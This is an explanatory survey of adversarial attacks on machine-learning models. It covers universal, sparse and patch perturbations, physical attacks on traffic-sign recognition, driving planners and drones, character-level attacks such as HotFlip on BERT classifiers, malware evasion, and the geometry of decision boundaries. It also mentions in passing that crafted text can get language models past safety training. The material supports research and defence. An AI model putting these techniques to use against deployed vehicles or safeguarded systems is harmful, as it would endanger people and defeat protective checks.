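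The singular vector method makes the perturbation universal by stacking the Jacobians for 64 images into one large matrix. With the same l-infinity budget of 10, the best perturbations changed 52 per cent of VGG-16's labels, 60 per cent of VGG-19's and 44 per cent of ResNet-50's. With only 16 images, they still changed 56 per cent of VGG-19's labels. The earlier algorithm reached only about 20 per cent with 128 images, but it had reached 77.8 per cent on VGG-19 with 10,000. The singular vector method therefore needs far less data, but its perturbations are not the strongest known.

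Layers near the input generally gave better perturbations than later layers. Many of the patterns looked like edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that they interfere with the edge detection that different networks learn in common. The transfer results support this, since the perturbation made from VGG-19 changed 60 per cent of VGG-16's labels, while the one made from VGG-16 itself changed 52 per cent. However, a larger singular value did not always mean a higher fooling rate, so the size of the disturbance in a layer only roughly predicts its effect on the final label.

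### Large changes in a small area

A universal perturbation still changes nearly every pixel by a small amount, whereas a sparse attack changes only a few pixels but can change each by any amount. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2025) adapts the singular vector method to sparse attacks with a truncated power method, which keeps only the largest entries at each step and sets the others to zero. In the three-pixel example, keeping only the largest entry of (4, −2, 2) would change only the first pixel.

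A patch attack requires the changed pixels to be next to one another:

altered image = (1 − m) × original image + m × patch

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any valid colour, but the patch's area is limited. An l-infinity budget would rule out most patches, because a patch may turn a black pixel white.

A linear classifier shows how the two constraints compare. Suppose it gives weights of equal size to the 784 pixels of an image, and every pixel starts at mid-grey. An attacker who changes each pixel by 0.1 in the best direction shifts the score by 78.4 times the size of one weight. In a patch, each pixel can change by 0.5, so a patch of 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, has about the same effect. If the weights instead differ in size and the largest are close together, a much smaller patch is enough.

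Anyone can see such a patch, but the attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera. Changing every pixel by a few brightness levels usually requires access to the image after the camera has taken it.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested both constraints on four driving planners, networks that turn camera images into a route for the car. Each planner scores a fixed set of candidate routes and chooses the one with the highest score. In simulation, the researchers placed a patch on another vehicle, covering half of the box around that vehicle. They optimised one patch per planner for use in every scene and compared it with a patch of random texture.

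| Planner | Collisions without a patch | With a random patch | With an optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random patch barely affected three planners and slightly affected DiffusionDrive. In a separate test on a single drive, it raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7 to 25 per cent, although the paper's text says random patches left collisions unchanged. All the rates for that drive are multiples of one-twelfth, so the increase may come from very few cases.

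A small-norm attack that changed the front camera's image by at most 8/255 did more damage, with a collision rate of 38.4 per cent for DiffusionDrive. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because this attack computed a new perturbation for every frame, while the same patch had to work in all of them.

### Attacks on physical objects

A physical perturbation must still work after printing and under changes in light, distance and angle. One that moves an input only just across the decision boundary may stop working after any of these.

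The three-pixel classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 gives the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) a score of 0.1. Suppose the lighting can raise or lower all the pixels together by 0.04, which moves the score by 0.08. The unaltered input then keeps a positive score in any light. An attacker has to change each pixel by slightly more than 0.025 to make the score negative in normal light, and by slightly more than 0.045 in the brightest light, where the score starts at 0.18.

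The standard method for finding such perturbations is expectation over transformation (EOT), from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker chooses a distribution of transformations, such as rotations, changes of distance and changes of lighting, and looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

the average over t of [log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x)]

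Here t is a random transformation, x is the original, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. The attacker cannot calculate the average exactly, so at each step they draw a few transformations, apply them to the current input, compute the gradient through each one and follow the average gradient.

For a solid object, x is the coloured texture on its surface, and t turns the texture into a picture of the object from some viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

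Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 flat images with random target classes. Across 1,000 random transformations of each, the classifier chose the target 96.4 per cent of the time on average. They then printed a turtle and a baseball in 3D and photographed each 100 times:

| Object | Chosen target | Labelled as target | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
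| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised ordinary prints of the same objects every time, so printing did not cause the errors. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, as in the three-pixel example.

Two earlier experiments dealt with the same problem in simpler ways. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face recognition networks fail to recognise the wearer or, in some cases, identify them as a chosen celebrity. They optimised the pattern over several photographs of the wearer, favoured smooth areas of colour because cameras blur fine detail, and penalised colours the printer could not reproduce.

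The other experiment put black and white stickers on a stop sign. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the researchers first ran an attack that penalised the sum of all the changes. This penalty tends to leave most pixels untouched, so the result shows where stickers would be most useful. A second attack chose the stickers' colours. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) reports that the target classifier gave the chosen wrong label to every image taken in the laboratory and to 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving vehicle.

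This test used a classifier, which only has to name the sign, but a car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Lu and colleagues found these stop signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. The paper instead proposes putting a sticker with small dots on the camera. The sticker affects every image the camera takes, so it acts as a physical universal perturbation.

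### Tests on commercial vehicles

Attackers rarely know what network a commercial car uses, so they have to rely on transfer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in February 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They used two public detectors to make stickers meant to hide a sign from the car, put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove past at 5 mph.

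Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when transferring them between models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, and still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it. They cleared it only after driving past its position. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work every time the car might detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

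Hiding a real sign from a car can be much harder than making a false one appear. Suppose the car observes an object five times independently, and an attack has an even chance of working each time. The chance of hiding a real sign all five times is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, while the chance of making a false one appear at least once is about 97 per cent.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because all six attacks on the fourth car also failed, and that car did not remember signs. The attacks transferred poorly in the study, but an attacker with access to a car's own network might do much better.

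False signs have worked far more often. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. They tested a false 5 km/h limit and a false "Children Crossing" sign on commercial cars from two leading brands, with ten drives for each set-up. The car displayed the false sign 97 per cent of the time.

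That figure measures what appeared on the car's screen, not whether the car braked. People could also mistake the pictures for real signs, which would weaken the claim that they are adversarial, so the researchers asked 121 participants. About 21 per cent thought the image contained a real sign.

Ma and colleagues also generated pictures in the same general way but without the part of the method that rewards detection. In simulation, detectors reported a stop sign in 0.9 per cent of cases with these pictures, compared with more than 80 per cent for the full method, so unusual pictures alone were not enough to produce the effect.

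Physical attacks can also use objects other than signs. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella with an adversarial pattern that draws a camera drone towards the person it is following. In tests on three commercial drones, this led to their capture or a crash.

A simpler pattern, repeated stripes, can mislead systems that judge distance with two cameras. These systems match each point in one image to the same point in the other, and a larger shift between the two means a nearer object. Repeated stripes make several matches look equally good. If the true shift is 20 pixels and the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the system may choose a shift of 30 pixels and report that an object 30 metres away is only 20 metres away.

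The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made the test car's estimate of the distance to part of that vehicle too short, an error large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement gives no success rates. It adds that fences and other regularly spaced objects produce similar patterns and can cause the same error without an attacker.

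### Words and characters

Text has no equivalent of slightly brightening a pixel. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers, but a step along it rarely ends at another word. Suppose "good" is stored as (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" as (0.8, 0.4). A gradient step from "good" might lead to (0.9, 0.1), which matches no word. The nearest word is "good", so rounding to it would undo the attack.

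*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to rank valid substitutions instead. The method represents each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with 1 for the character present and 0 for the rest. Replacing character a with character b changes the first entry from 1 to 0 and the second from 0 to 1. The estimated effect on the loss is

gradient entry for b − gradient entry for a

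If the gradient at one position is 0.1 for "o", 0.3 for "u" and 0.7 for "a", then changing "o" to "a" should raise the loss by 0.6 and changing it to "u" by 0.2. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible substitution in the text. The estimate is inexact because the gradient describes very small changes and a substitution is a large one, so the attacker runs the model on the most promising candidates to check them.

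To change several characters, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the best few sequences of changes at each step and extends them. *White-to-Black* (2019) reports that the number of forward and backward passes this requires is roughly the number of sequences kept multiplied by the number of changes. It also trains a second model to imitate HotFlip's choices. According to *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), using this second model made the attack ten times faster on a classifier of toxic comments.

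HotFlip can also replace whole words, but then the attacker has to avoid changing the meaning. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review will probably change a classifier's answer, but the answer should change because the review now means something different. According to the survey, HotFlip found only a few successful examples with one or two substitutions under strict constraints.

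Misspellings avoid some of this difficulty, because readers can usually still tell which word the writer meant. For example, a classifier might judge the review "the acting was good but the plot was thin" by adding up the weights of its words. If "good" has a weight of 2, "thin" has a weight of −1.5 and the others have a weight of zero, the score is 0.5 and the output is "positive". The classifier gives a misspelled word a weight of zero because it doesn't recognise it, so misspelling "good" lowers the score to −1.5 and changes the output. Misspelling a word chosen at random would succeed only one time in nine, because none of the other eight words has this effect.

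In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton attacked a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. Changing one chosen character in each text reduced its accuracy from 90.3 to 45.8 per cent. They then added a second model, trained on random typing errors, that guesses the intended word before the classifier reads it. Accuracy under attack rose to 75 per cent, so training on random errors gave substantial protection against chosen ones.

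Universal attacks can also target text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on models that match images with captions. The attack adds one fixed perturbation to every image and puts the same replacement word into every caption, replacing no more than a set number of words.

Attackers can also craft text that gets a language model past its safety training.

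### Programs and network traffic

A malware detector usually works with features, which are measurements of a program such as its size or the functions it calls. An attack in feature space changes these numbers directly, while an attack in problem space has to produce a real program that has the new numbers and still works as intended.

Suppose a detector labels a program as malware when this score is positive:

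2 × (1 if the program encrypts files, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of common library functions) + 0.01 × (size in kilobytes) − 1

A ransomware program encrypts files, uses two common functions and takes up 50 kilobytes, so its score is 0.5. The encryption feature has the largest gradient, and reducing it from 1 to 0.7 would lower the score to −0.1. But a program either encrypts files or doesn't, so the feature can only be 1 or 0, and setting it to 0 would make the ransomware useless to the attacker.

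The attacker can add harmless library functions instead, but if each one adds 10 kilobytes, it lowers the score by 0.4 rather than 0.5. Two of them bring the score to −0.3. A search in feature space could easily leave out the side effect of growth in size.

Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues described these difficulties in general terms in 2020. The attacker needs a set of feasible changes, and the result must keep its function, look plausible and survive any cleaning the defender applies first. There is usually no way to work backwards from a list of features to a program, so attackers tend to start with changes known to be safe and use the gradient or the detector's outputs to choose among them.

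Network traffic has similar constraints. A connection with 10 packets averaging 100 bytes carries 1,000 bytes in total. Adding a 500-byte packet changes the number of packets to 11, the total to 1,500 and the average to about 136. An attack that changed only the average would produce values that no real traffic could have. The attacker also has little control over the packets that the other computer sends back.

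These constraints also apply to random perturbations. Gaussian noise added to a program's features would rarely correspond to a working program, so it is a poor control for a problem-space attack. A fairer test would compare the attacker's edits with the same number of edits drawn at random from the same set of safe edits.

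## Why aimed perturbations can be far smaller than random ones

Random noise usually does little harm because its effects on the model's score mostly cancel, while an attacker changes every pixel so as to move the score in the same direction. Simple arithmetic shows this for a linear classifier, but researchers have disagreed about how much of it applies to neural networks.

### Effects that add up and effects that cancel

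Suppose a linear classifier takes greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels. Each of its 10,000 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01, and it gives one image a score of 0.5. An attacker has to lower that score by 0.5 to change the output, so the image's margin is 0.5.

With an l-infinity budget of 0.01, the attacker moves each pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all of them together lower it by 1.0, twice the margin. For any linear classifier, the largest possible change is

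ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of the weights, the sum of their sizes, which is 100 in this example.

If the signs are random, each pixel still moves the score by 0.0001, but it is equally likely to raise or lower it. The average effect is zero. The variances of independent effects add up, so the variance of the total is 10,000 × 0.0001², and its standard deviation is 0.01. In general, the typical change is

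ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂

The aimed change is therefore 100 times the typical random one, although both perturbations alter every pixel by the same amount.

Counting signs gives the same answer. With this budget, the attacker needs the right sign for 75 per cent of the pixels. Random signs are right for 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, so the chance of reaching 75 per cent is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰. But an attacker who knows roughly the right direction can find many adversarial examples, because a quarter of the signs can be wrong.

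Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using the part of this calculation that covers aimed perturbations. If n weights have an average size of m, an aimed perturbation can change the score by εmn. This grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε. They concluded that a linear model with enough inputs can have adversarial examples, and that neural networks are linear enough to have them for the same reason. On this view, adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space rather than isolated points scattered throughout it.

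In the calculation above, zero-mean noise has no effect on the score on average, so training on noise should give little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST. A maxout network trained with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4 per cent for an ordinary one. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent, although that network was also larger.

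The attacker's advantage in the l-infinity norm depends on the ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂, which reaches its maximum, √n, when all the weights have the same size. If only one pixel has a nonzero weight, the ratio is 1 and the attacker's only advantage is knowing which way to move that pixel.

In the l2 norm, the advantage of aiming doesn't depend on the weights. The shortest perturbation that causes an error runs along the weight vector and has length 0.5/‖w‖₂ = 0.5. In a random direction, the score typically changes by only 1/√10,000 = 0.01 per unit of distance, so the perturbation has to be about 50 long. Counting both ways along each line, about a third of random directions reach the boundary within 50, about 5 per cent within 25, and fewer than one in 10²² within 5, which is still ten times the attacker's distance.

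### The square-root rule

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this comparison into theorems that also cover cases between the two extremes. Suppose an input has d values. Someone picks m directions at random, and the attacker may combine them in any proportions but may not use any others. With m = 1 this is random noise whose size and sign the attacker can choose, and with m = d it is an ordinary attack. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the output has an l2 size of about

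√(d/m) × the distance to the nearest error

The proof uses the projection of the weight vector onto the permitted directions, which is the part of the vector that lies in them. The attacker changes the score fastest by moving along this projection. If the projection is half as long as the full vector, the score changes half as fast and the attacker has to move twice as far.

The typical length of the projection follows from a symmetry argument. Projecting a fixed vector onto m random directions is equivalent to keeping m coordinates of a random vector. If that vector has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The m coordinates therefore have an average squared length of m/d, so their typical length is √(m/d). Dividing the attacker's distance by this length gives the rule.

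The table shows how many times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation the restricted ones have to be.

| Input | Values | One random direction | Best of 10 random dimensions combined | Best within a random 1% of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 | 9 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55 | 18 | 10 |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 123 | 10 |

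The last column shows that an attacker limited to 1 per cent of the dimensions, chosen at random, needs a perturbation only ten times as large. In many photographs, that would still be hard to see. Fawzi and colleagues also built a set of permitted directions from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about one direction for every 228 input values. A faint combination of these words was enough to change the label a network gave an image.

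The formula is precise when m is large. Fawzi and colleagues prove that when m is at least 250, the distance to a given wrong class is within about 15 per cent of the formula's value, with a probability of at least 90 per cent. For a single random direction, their bounds at the same confidence level run from 0.3 to 33 times √d. Much of that range is unavoidable, because a random direction may be almost parallel to the boundary.

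### How flat the boundary has to be

The projection argument assumes a flat boundary, but the boundaries of neural networks can curve. The argument is less reliable for random perturbations than for aimed ones because random perturbations travel much further, mostly parallel to the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is a distance r from the image and curves like a sphere of radius R. A restricted perturbation needs a length of about s = r√(d/m) to reach the boundary if the boundary is nearly flat. Over that distance, the boundary deviates from a flat surface by about s²/(2R). This deviation must be small compared with r for the estimate to hold, so R must be much larger than rd/(2m).

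The theorem for nonlinear classifiers has a condition of the same form. Fawzi and colleagues measure the boundary's curvature by the radius of the largest ball that touches it from one side without crossing it, taken at the point where that radius is smallest. If m is 1 per cent of d and large enough for the bounds to be tight, the theorem requires this radius to be at least about 500 times the distance to the nearest error. The distance within the random subspace is then between roughly 0.9 and 1.5 times the value from the rule. The condition applies separately to the boundary between the correct class and each nearby wrong class, so sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

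Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation, first in all dimensions and then in a random subspace. The table gives the average ratio of the two sizes.

| Share of dimensions allowed | Predicted ratio | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
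| 1/16 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The agreement is very close for a formula with no adjustable constants. The slight excess at the bottom of the table could come from curvature or random variation in the length of the projection. The tests go no lower than 1 per cent of the dimensions, which is still about 1,500 for an ImageNet photograph, so they do not cover the case of a single random direction.

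There is less direct evidence that networks meet the curvature condition. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the worst-case curvature, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries looked nearly straight except at the corners between classes. For one classifier, the curvature in the slices was low enough to satisfy the condition when m is a thousandth of d. But each slice contained a random direction, so a boundary that curves sharply in a few directions could look flat in every slice.

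### Other kinds of noise

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the rule to noise that is not equally likely to point in every direction. It also replaced the curvature condition with the simpler requirement that the boundary lie between two parallel planes near the closest boundary point. This allows the boundary to have small kinks, as the boundaries of many real networks do.

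Their measure is the noise level at which a small share of random draws, usually 1.5 per cent, changes the label. They compare it with the distance to the nearest error in the same norm:

- For noise spread evenly over a ball in the l2 norm, the ratio is of order √d whatever the weights are.
- For noise that changes each value by an independent, uniformly distributed amount up to a limit, the ratio is of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If the weights themselves are random, this is about 0.8√d.
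- For Gaussian noise, the ratio depends on how much of the noise falls in directions to which the classifier is sensitive. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the ratio is again of order √d.

For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient at the nearest boundary point takes the place of the weights. Franceschi and colleagues set the one constant in their estimate using a linear MNIST classifier, then applied the estimate unchanged to VGG-19 on ImageNet. It predicted the network's robustness well for all the norms they tried. With this constant, the l2 noise that changes 1.5 per cent of labels is about √d/2 times as large as the smallest aimed perturbation, or roughly 200 times as large for an ImageNet photograph.

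The rule also predicts how coarsely a photograph can be stored before its label changes. Rounding colours to fewer levels adds an error that behaves much like uniform noise. If an attacker could change a photograph's label by moving every value by a tenth of a brightness level, the rule predicts that the label would survive rounding to values about 32 levels apart, which leaves only 8 of the original 256 levels. In a test on 8,000 images, most kept their labels at about this coarseness, even though they were obviously distorted.

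The rule was less accurate for some images in the Gaussian case, where the researchers added noise only to nearly white pixels. They expected a ratio between half and twice √d. Most images fell roughly in that range, but the ratio could exceed it for images with many white pixels, probably because white pixels are often background and the noise misses the parts of the image that affect the classifier most.

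Noise can also be unusually harmful if it favours directions a model is sensitive to. This probably explains why the random stripes that Square Attack starts with fooled VGG-16 so often.

### A ratio does not explain a distance

The square-root rule gives only the ratio of the two distances, so it can hold even when both are large. If an attacker has to turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog to change the classifier's output, random noise still has to be √d times larger to do the same, but the photograph has no adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour and inputs with many dimensions were enough to make the aimed distance itself small.

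Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this argument ignores how the score itself grows with the number of pixels. If an image gains pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the attacker can change the score by more, but the score is also larger. If the image in the 10,000-pixel example had four times as many pixels and the margin rose from 0.5 to 2.0, the attacker would still have to change each pixel by 0.005.

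They checked this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. At both sizes it misclassified 2.7 per cent of the unaltered digits. To raise the error rate to 99 per cent, they needed perturbations with an l2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The average change per pixel was therefore about 0.16 for both, and the perturbations looked equally strong.

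This result weakens the claim that more dimensions make attacks harder to see. The comparison with noise still holds, because the attack stays as visible as before while random noise becomes even less effective, which raises the predicted ratio from 28 to 200.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker who follows the gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey at the decision boundary and white beyond it, at which point the image really belongs to the other class. The square-root rule still gives a ratio of 100, so a large ratio is not evidence of a flaw in the model.

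### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary can lie close to the data and still separate the classes just as well. Images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The classifier can give a large weight to a direction in which the training images barely vary, with little effect on how it labels them.

Suppose the data vary along two axes, with a variance of 1 along the first and 0.000001 along the second. Two decision boundaries pass through the centre of the data, one tilted 9 degrees from the perpendicular to the first axis and the other tilted 81 degrees. If the data follow a normal distribution, the two boundaries classify only 0.2 per cent of points differently. But a point one unit from the centre along the first axis is 0.99 units from the first boundary and only 0.16 from the second. An attacker can cross the second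 boundary by moving the point mostly along the second axis, to where real data almost never fall.

To see whether training produces such tilts, Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, using seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. They compared the direction of each classifier's weights with the direction of the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The two directions were almost the same under the strongest penalty and almost at right angles under a weak one. The weakly penalised classifier fitted the training digits nearly perfectly but made more errors on new digits. Its adversarial perturbations were also smaller and looked like meaningless noise, as they do for deep networks.

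Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks are vulnerable because of a similar kind of overfitting. This is still a hypothesis, because all their experiments used linear classifiers and they did not know how to regularise a deep network well enough to test it. But they show that two linear classifiers with the same number of inputs can have very different distances to the nearest error.

They also found a case in which random noise can easily cause errors. After rescaling the digits so that every direction had the same variance, they trained a classifier that performed well on normal digits but misclassified inputs only about 10⁻¹⁸ away from them. Even 28 times that distance is negligible, so almost any disturbance could change the output. A large ratio therefore protects a model from noise only if the aimed distance is not too small. Ford and colleagues later applied the rule in reverse,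 using error rates in noise to estimate the distance to the nearest error.

### How linear neural networks are

There is some evidence that neural networks behave as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. When they followed an FGSM perturbation outwards from an MNIST digit, the logits of a maxout network changed in long, nearly straight lines. On adversarial examples that both the maxout network and a softmax classifier with no hidden layers got wrong, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose response falls away from a central point, the figure was 54.3 per cent.

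Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption more directly. Many networks use functions that are linear on either side of a bend, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions of its input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method finds every point where a straight line through that space passes from one region into another.

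The line between an image and its FGSM example crossed many regions, whereas under the strict version of the assumption both would lie in the same one. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, with half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. The slope also varied greatly between regions, with the gradient along the line differing from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 per cent on average.

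Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. Their result shows that the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the model's behaviour further from that image, which fits the advantage of iterative attacks over FGSM. But the square-root rule only requires the decision boundary to be roughly flat, which is a weaker condition. For example, cubing the score of a linear classifier makes the score strongly nonlinear but leaves every predicted class, and so the boundary, unchanged.

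They also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance. It is hard to blame vulnerability on too much linearity if the more robust networks are also more linear. A linear model can be robust if its score changes slowly compared with its margin.

### Fifty directions to an error

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of the boundary itself in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the smallest perturbation that changed the label, then the smallest one at right angles to it that also changed the label, then the smallest at right angles to both, and so on, stopping after 50 directions.

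The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. In the ordinarily trained network, perturbations along the fiftieth direction were still hard to see. The boundary also usually stayed close along random combinations of the directions. These findings contradict the idea that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets.

The table shows the share of images classified correctly after a perturbation of fixed l2 size along the first, second, fifth and tenth directions.

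| Network | l2 size | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1 | 36.3% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2 | 1.8% | 18.3% | 83.5% | 93.6% |

Flat boundaries would not give the CIFAR-10 result. With two classes and a flat boundary, the first direction is perpendicular to the boundary, and any direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. With ten classes, there are nine boundaries around the correct class, so if they were all flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions. The search was approximate and kept pixel values within their limits, which could add some directions, but probably not 41 more for every image, so the boundaries must bend in ways that keep them close to the image.

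Paiton and colleagues measured this curvature for 50 images and found that it was much larger in adversarial directions than in random ones. This helps explain why the square-root rule works so well even though boundaries are not flat everywhere. A random perturbation mostly travels in directions where the boundary curves little, so its effect is about the same as if the whole boundary were flat. The theorem's strict condition also covers the most curved directions, so it may well fail for these networks.

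Aimed perturbations with an l2 size of 0.1 were enough to change the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network's label for almost half the images. This size is an average change of about half a brightness level per value. By the square-root rule, a random perturbation would typically have to be about 55 times as large, or about 25 levels per value on average.

Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it. Combined with Sotoudeh and Thakur's results, this is fairly strong evidence that curvature is correlated with vulnerability, although neither study shows which causes the other.

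The MNIST results differ from those on CIFAR-10. A perturbation size that fooled the network on nearly every digit in the first direction fooled it on very few in the tenth, and for more than 95 per cent of digits the search found fewer than 30 directions. This may be partly because most MNIST pixels are already black or white, so their values can move only one way. Even on CIFAR-10, 50 directions are less than 2 per cent of the 3,072 dimensions, so the measurements do not establish how far the vulnerable region extends.

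### Networks with random weights

Adversarial examples do not require training at all. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a convolutional network with random weights usually changes its output after a perturbation with an l2 size of order

‖x‖/√d

where ‖x‖ is the l2 size of the input. A single step along the gradient is enough to find such a perturbation. Earlier proofs had established similar distances for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer.

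The theorem holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent under these assumptions:

- The network has two classes, and its weights are independent Gaussian values on the scale that developers commonly use before training starts.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and the layers do not widen too much from one to the next.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to its total input, is smooth. This rules out the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.
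- The input is large enough, no value in it exceeds 1 in size, and most values are not close to zero.

The main argument has three steps. First, the network's score is usually no larger than some constant a, however many values the input has. Second, the gradient of the score usually has a length of at least another constant, C. Third, the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so its length there stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the score by at least

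(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so the score changes sign. The distance 2a/C does not depend on the input dimension d, while ‖x‖ grows with √d, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the image as d increases. Daniely and Mehalel need a more technical argument to replace the gradual path with a single step.

The theorem also helps reconcile Goodfellow and colleagues' argument with Tanay and Griffin's result. In a linear classifier with random weights, the weights are unrelated to the image, so the pixels' contributions to the score largely cancel, as those of random noise do. As the number of pixels n grows, the score grows only with √n, while the change an attacker can make to it grows with n. More pixels then make attacks less visible, as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. With Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, training had aligned the weights with the image, so the score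 also grew with n and the extra pixels gave the attacker no advantage.

A trained network probably lies between these cases, since training aligns it with some features of the data but may leave it sensitive in many other directions. The theorem can't show how far training moves a network from its random starting point. It also describes changes in output rather than errors, because an untrained network hasn't learned to give correct answers.

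## What random noise reveals about adversarial examples and how far it protects against them

The distance from an input to a decision boundary determines how often random noise pushes the input across it, so we can estimate the distance to a model's nearest error from its error rate in noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples have a common cause. In their view, a classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images will also have errors very close to the clean images, so the small size of adversarial perturbations needs no separate explanation.

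### From an error rate to a distance
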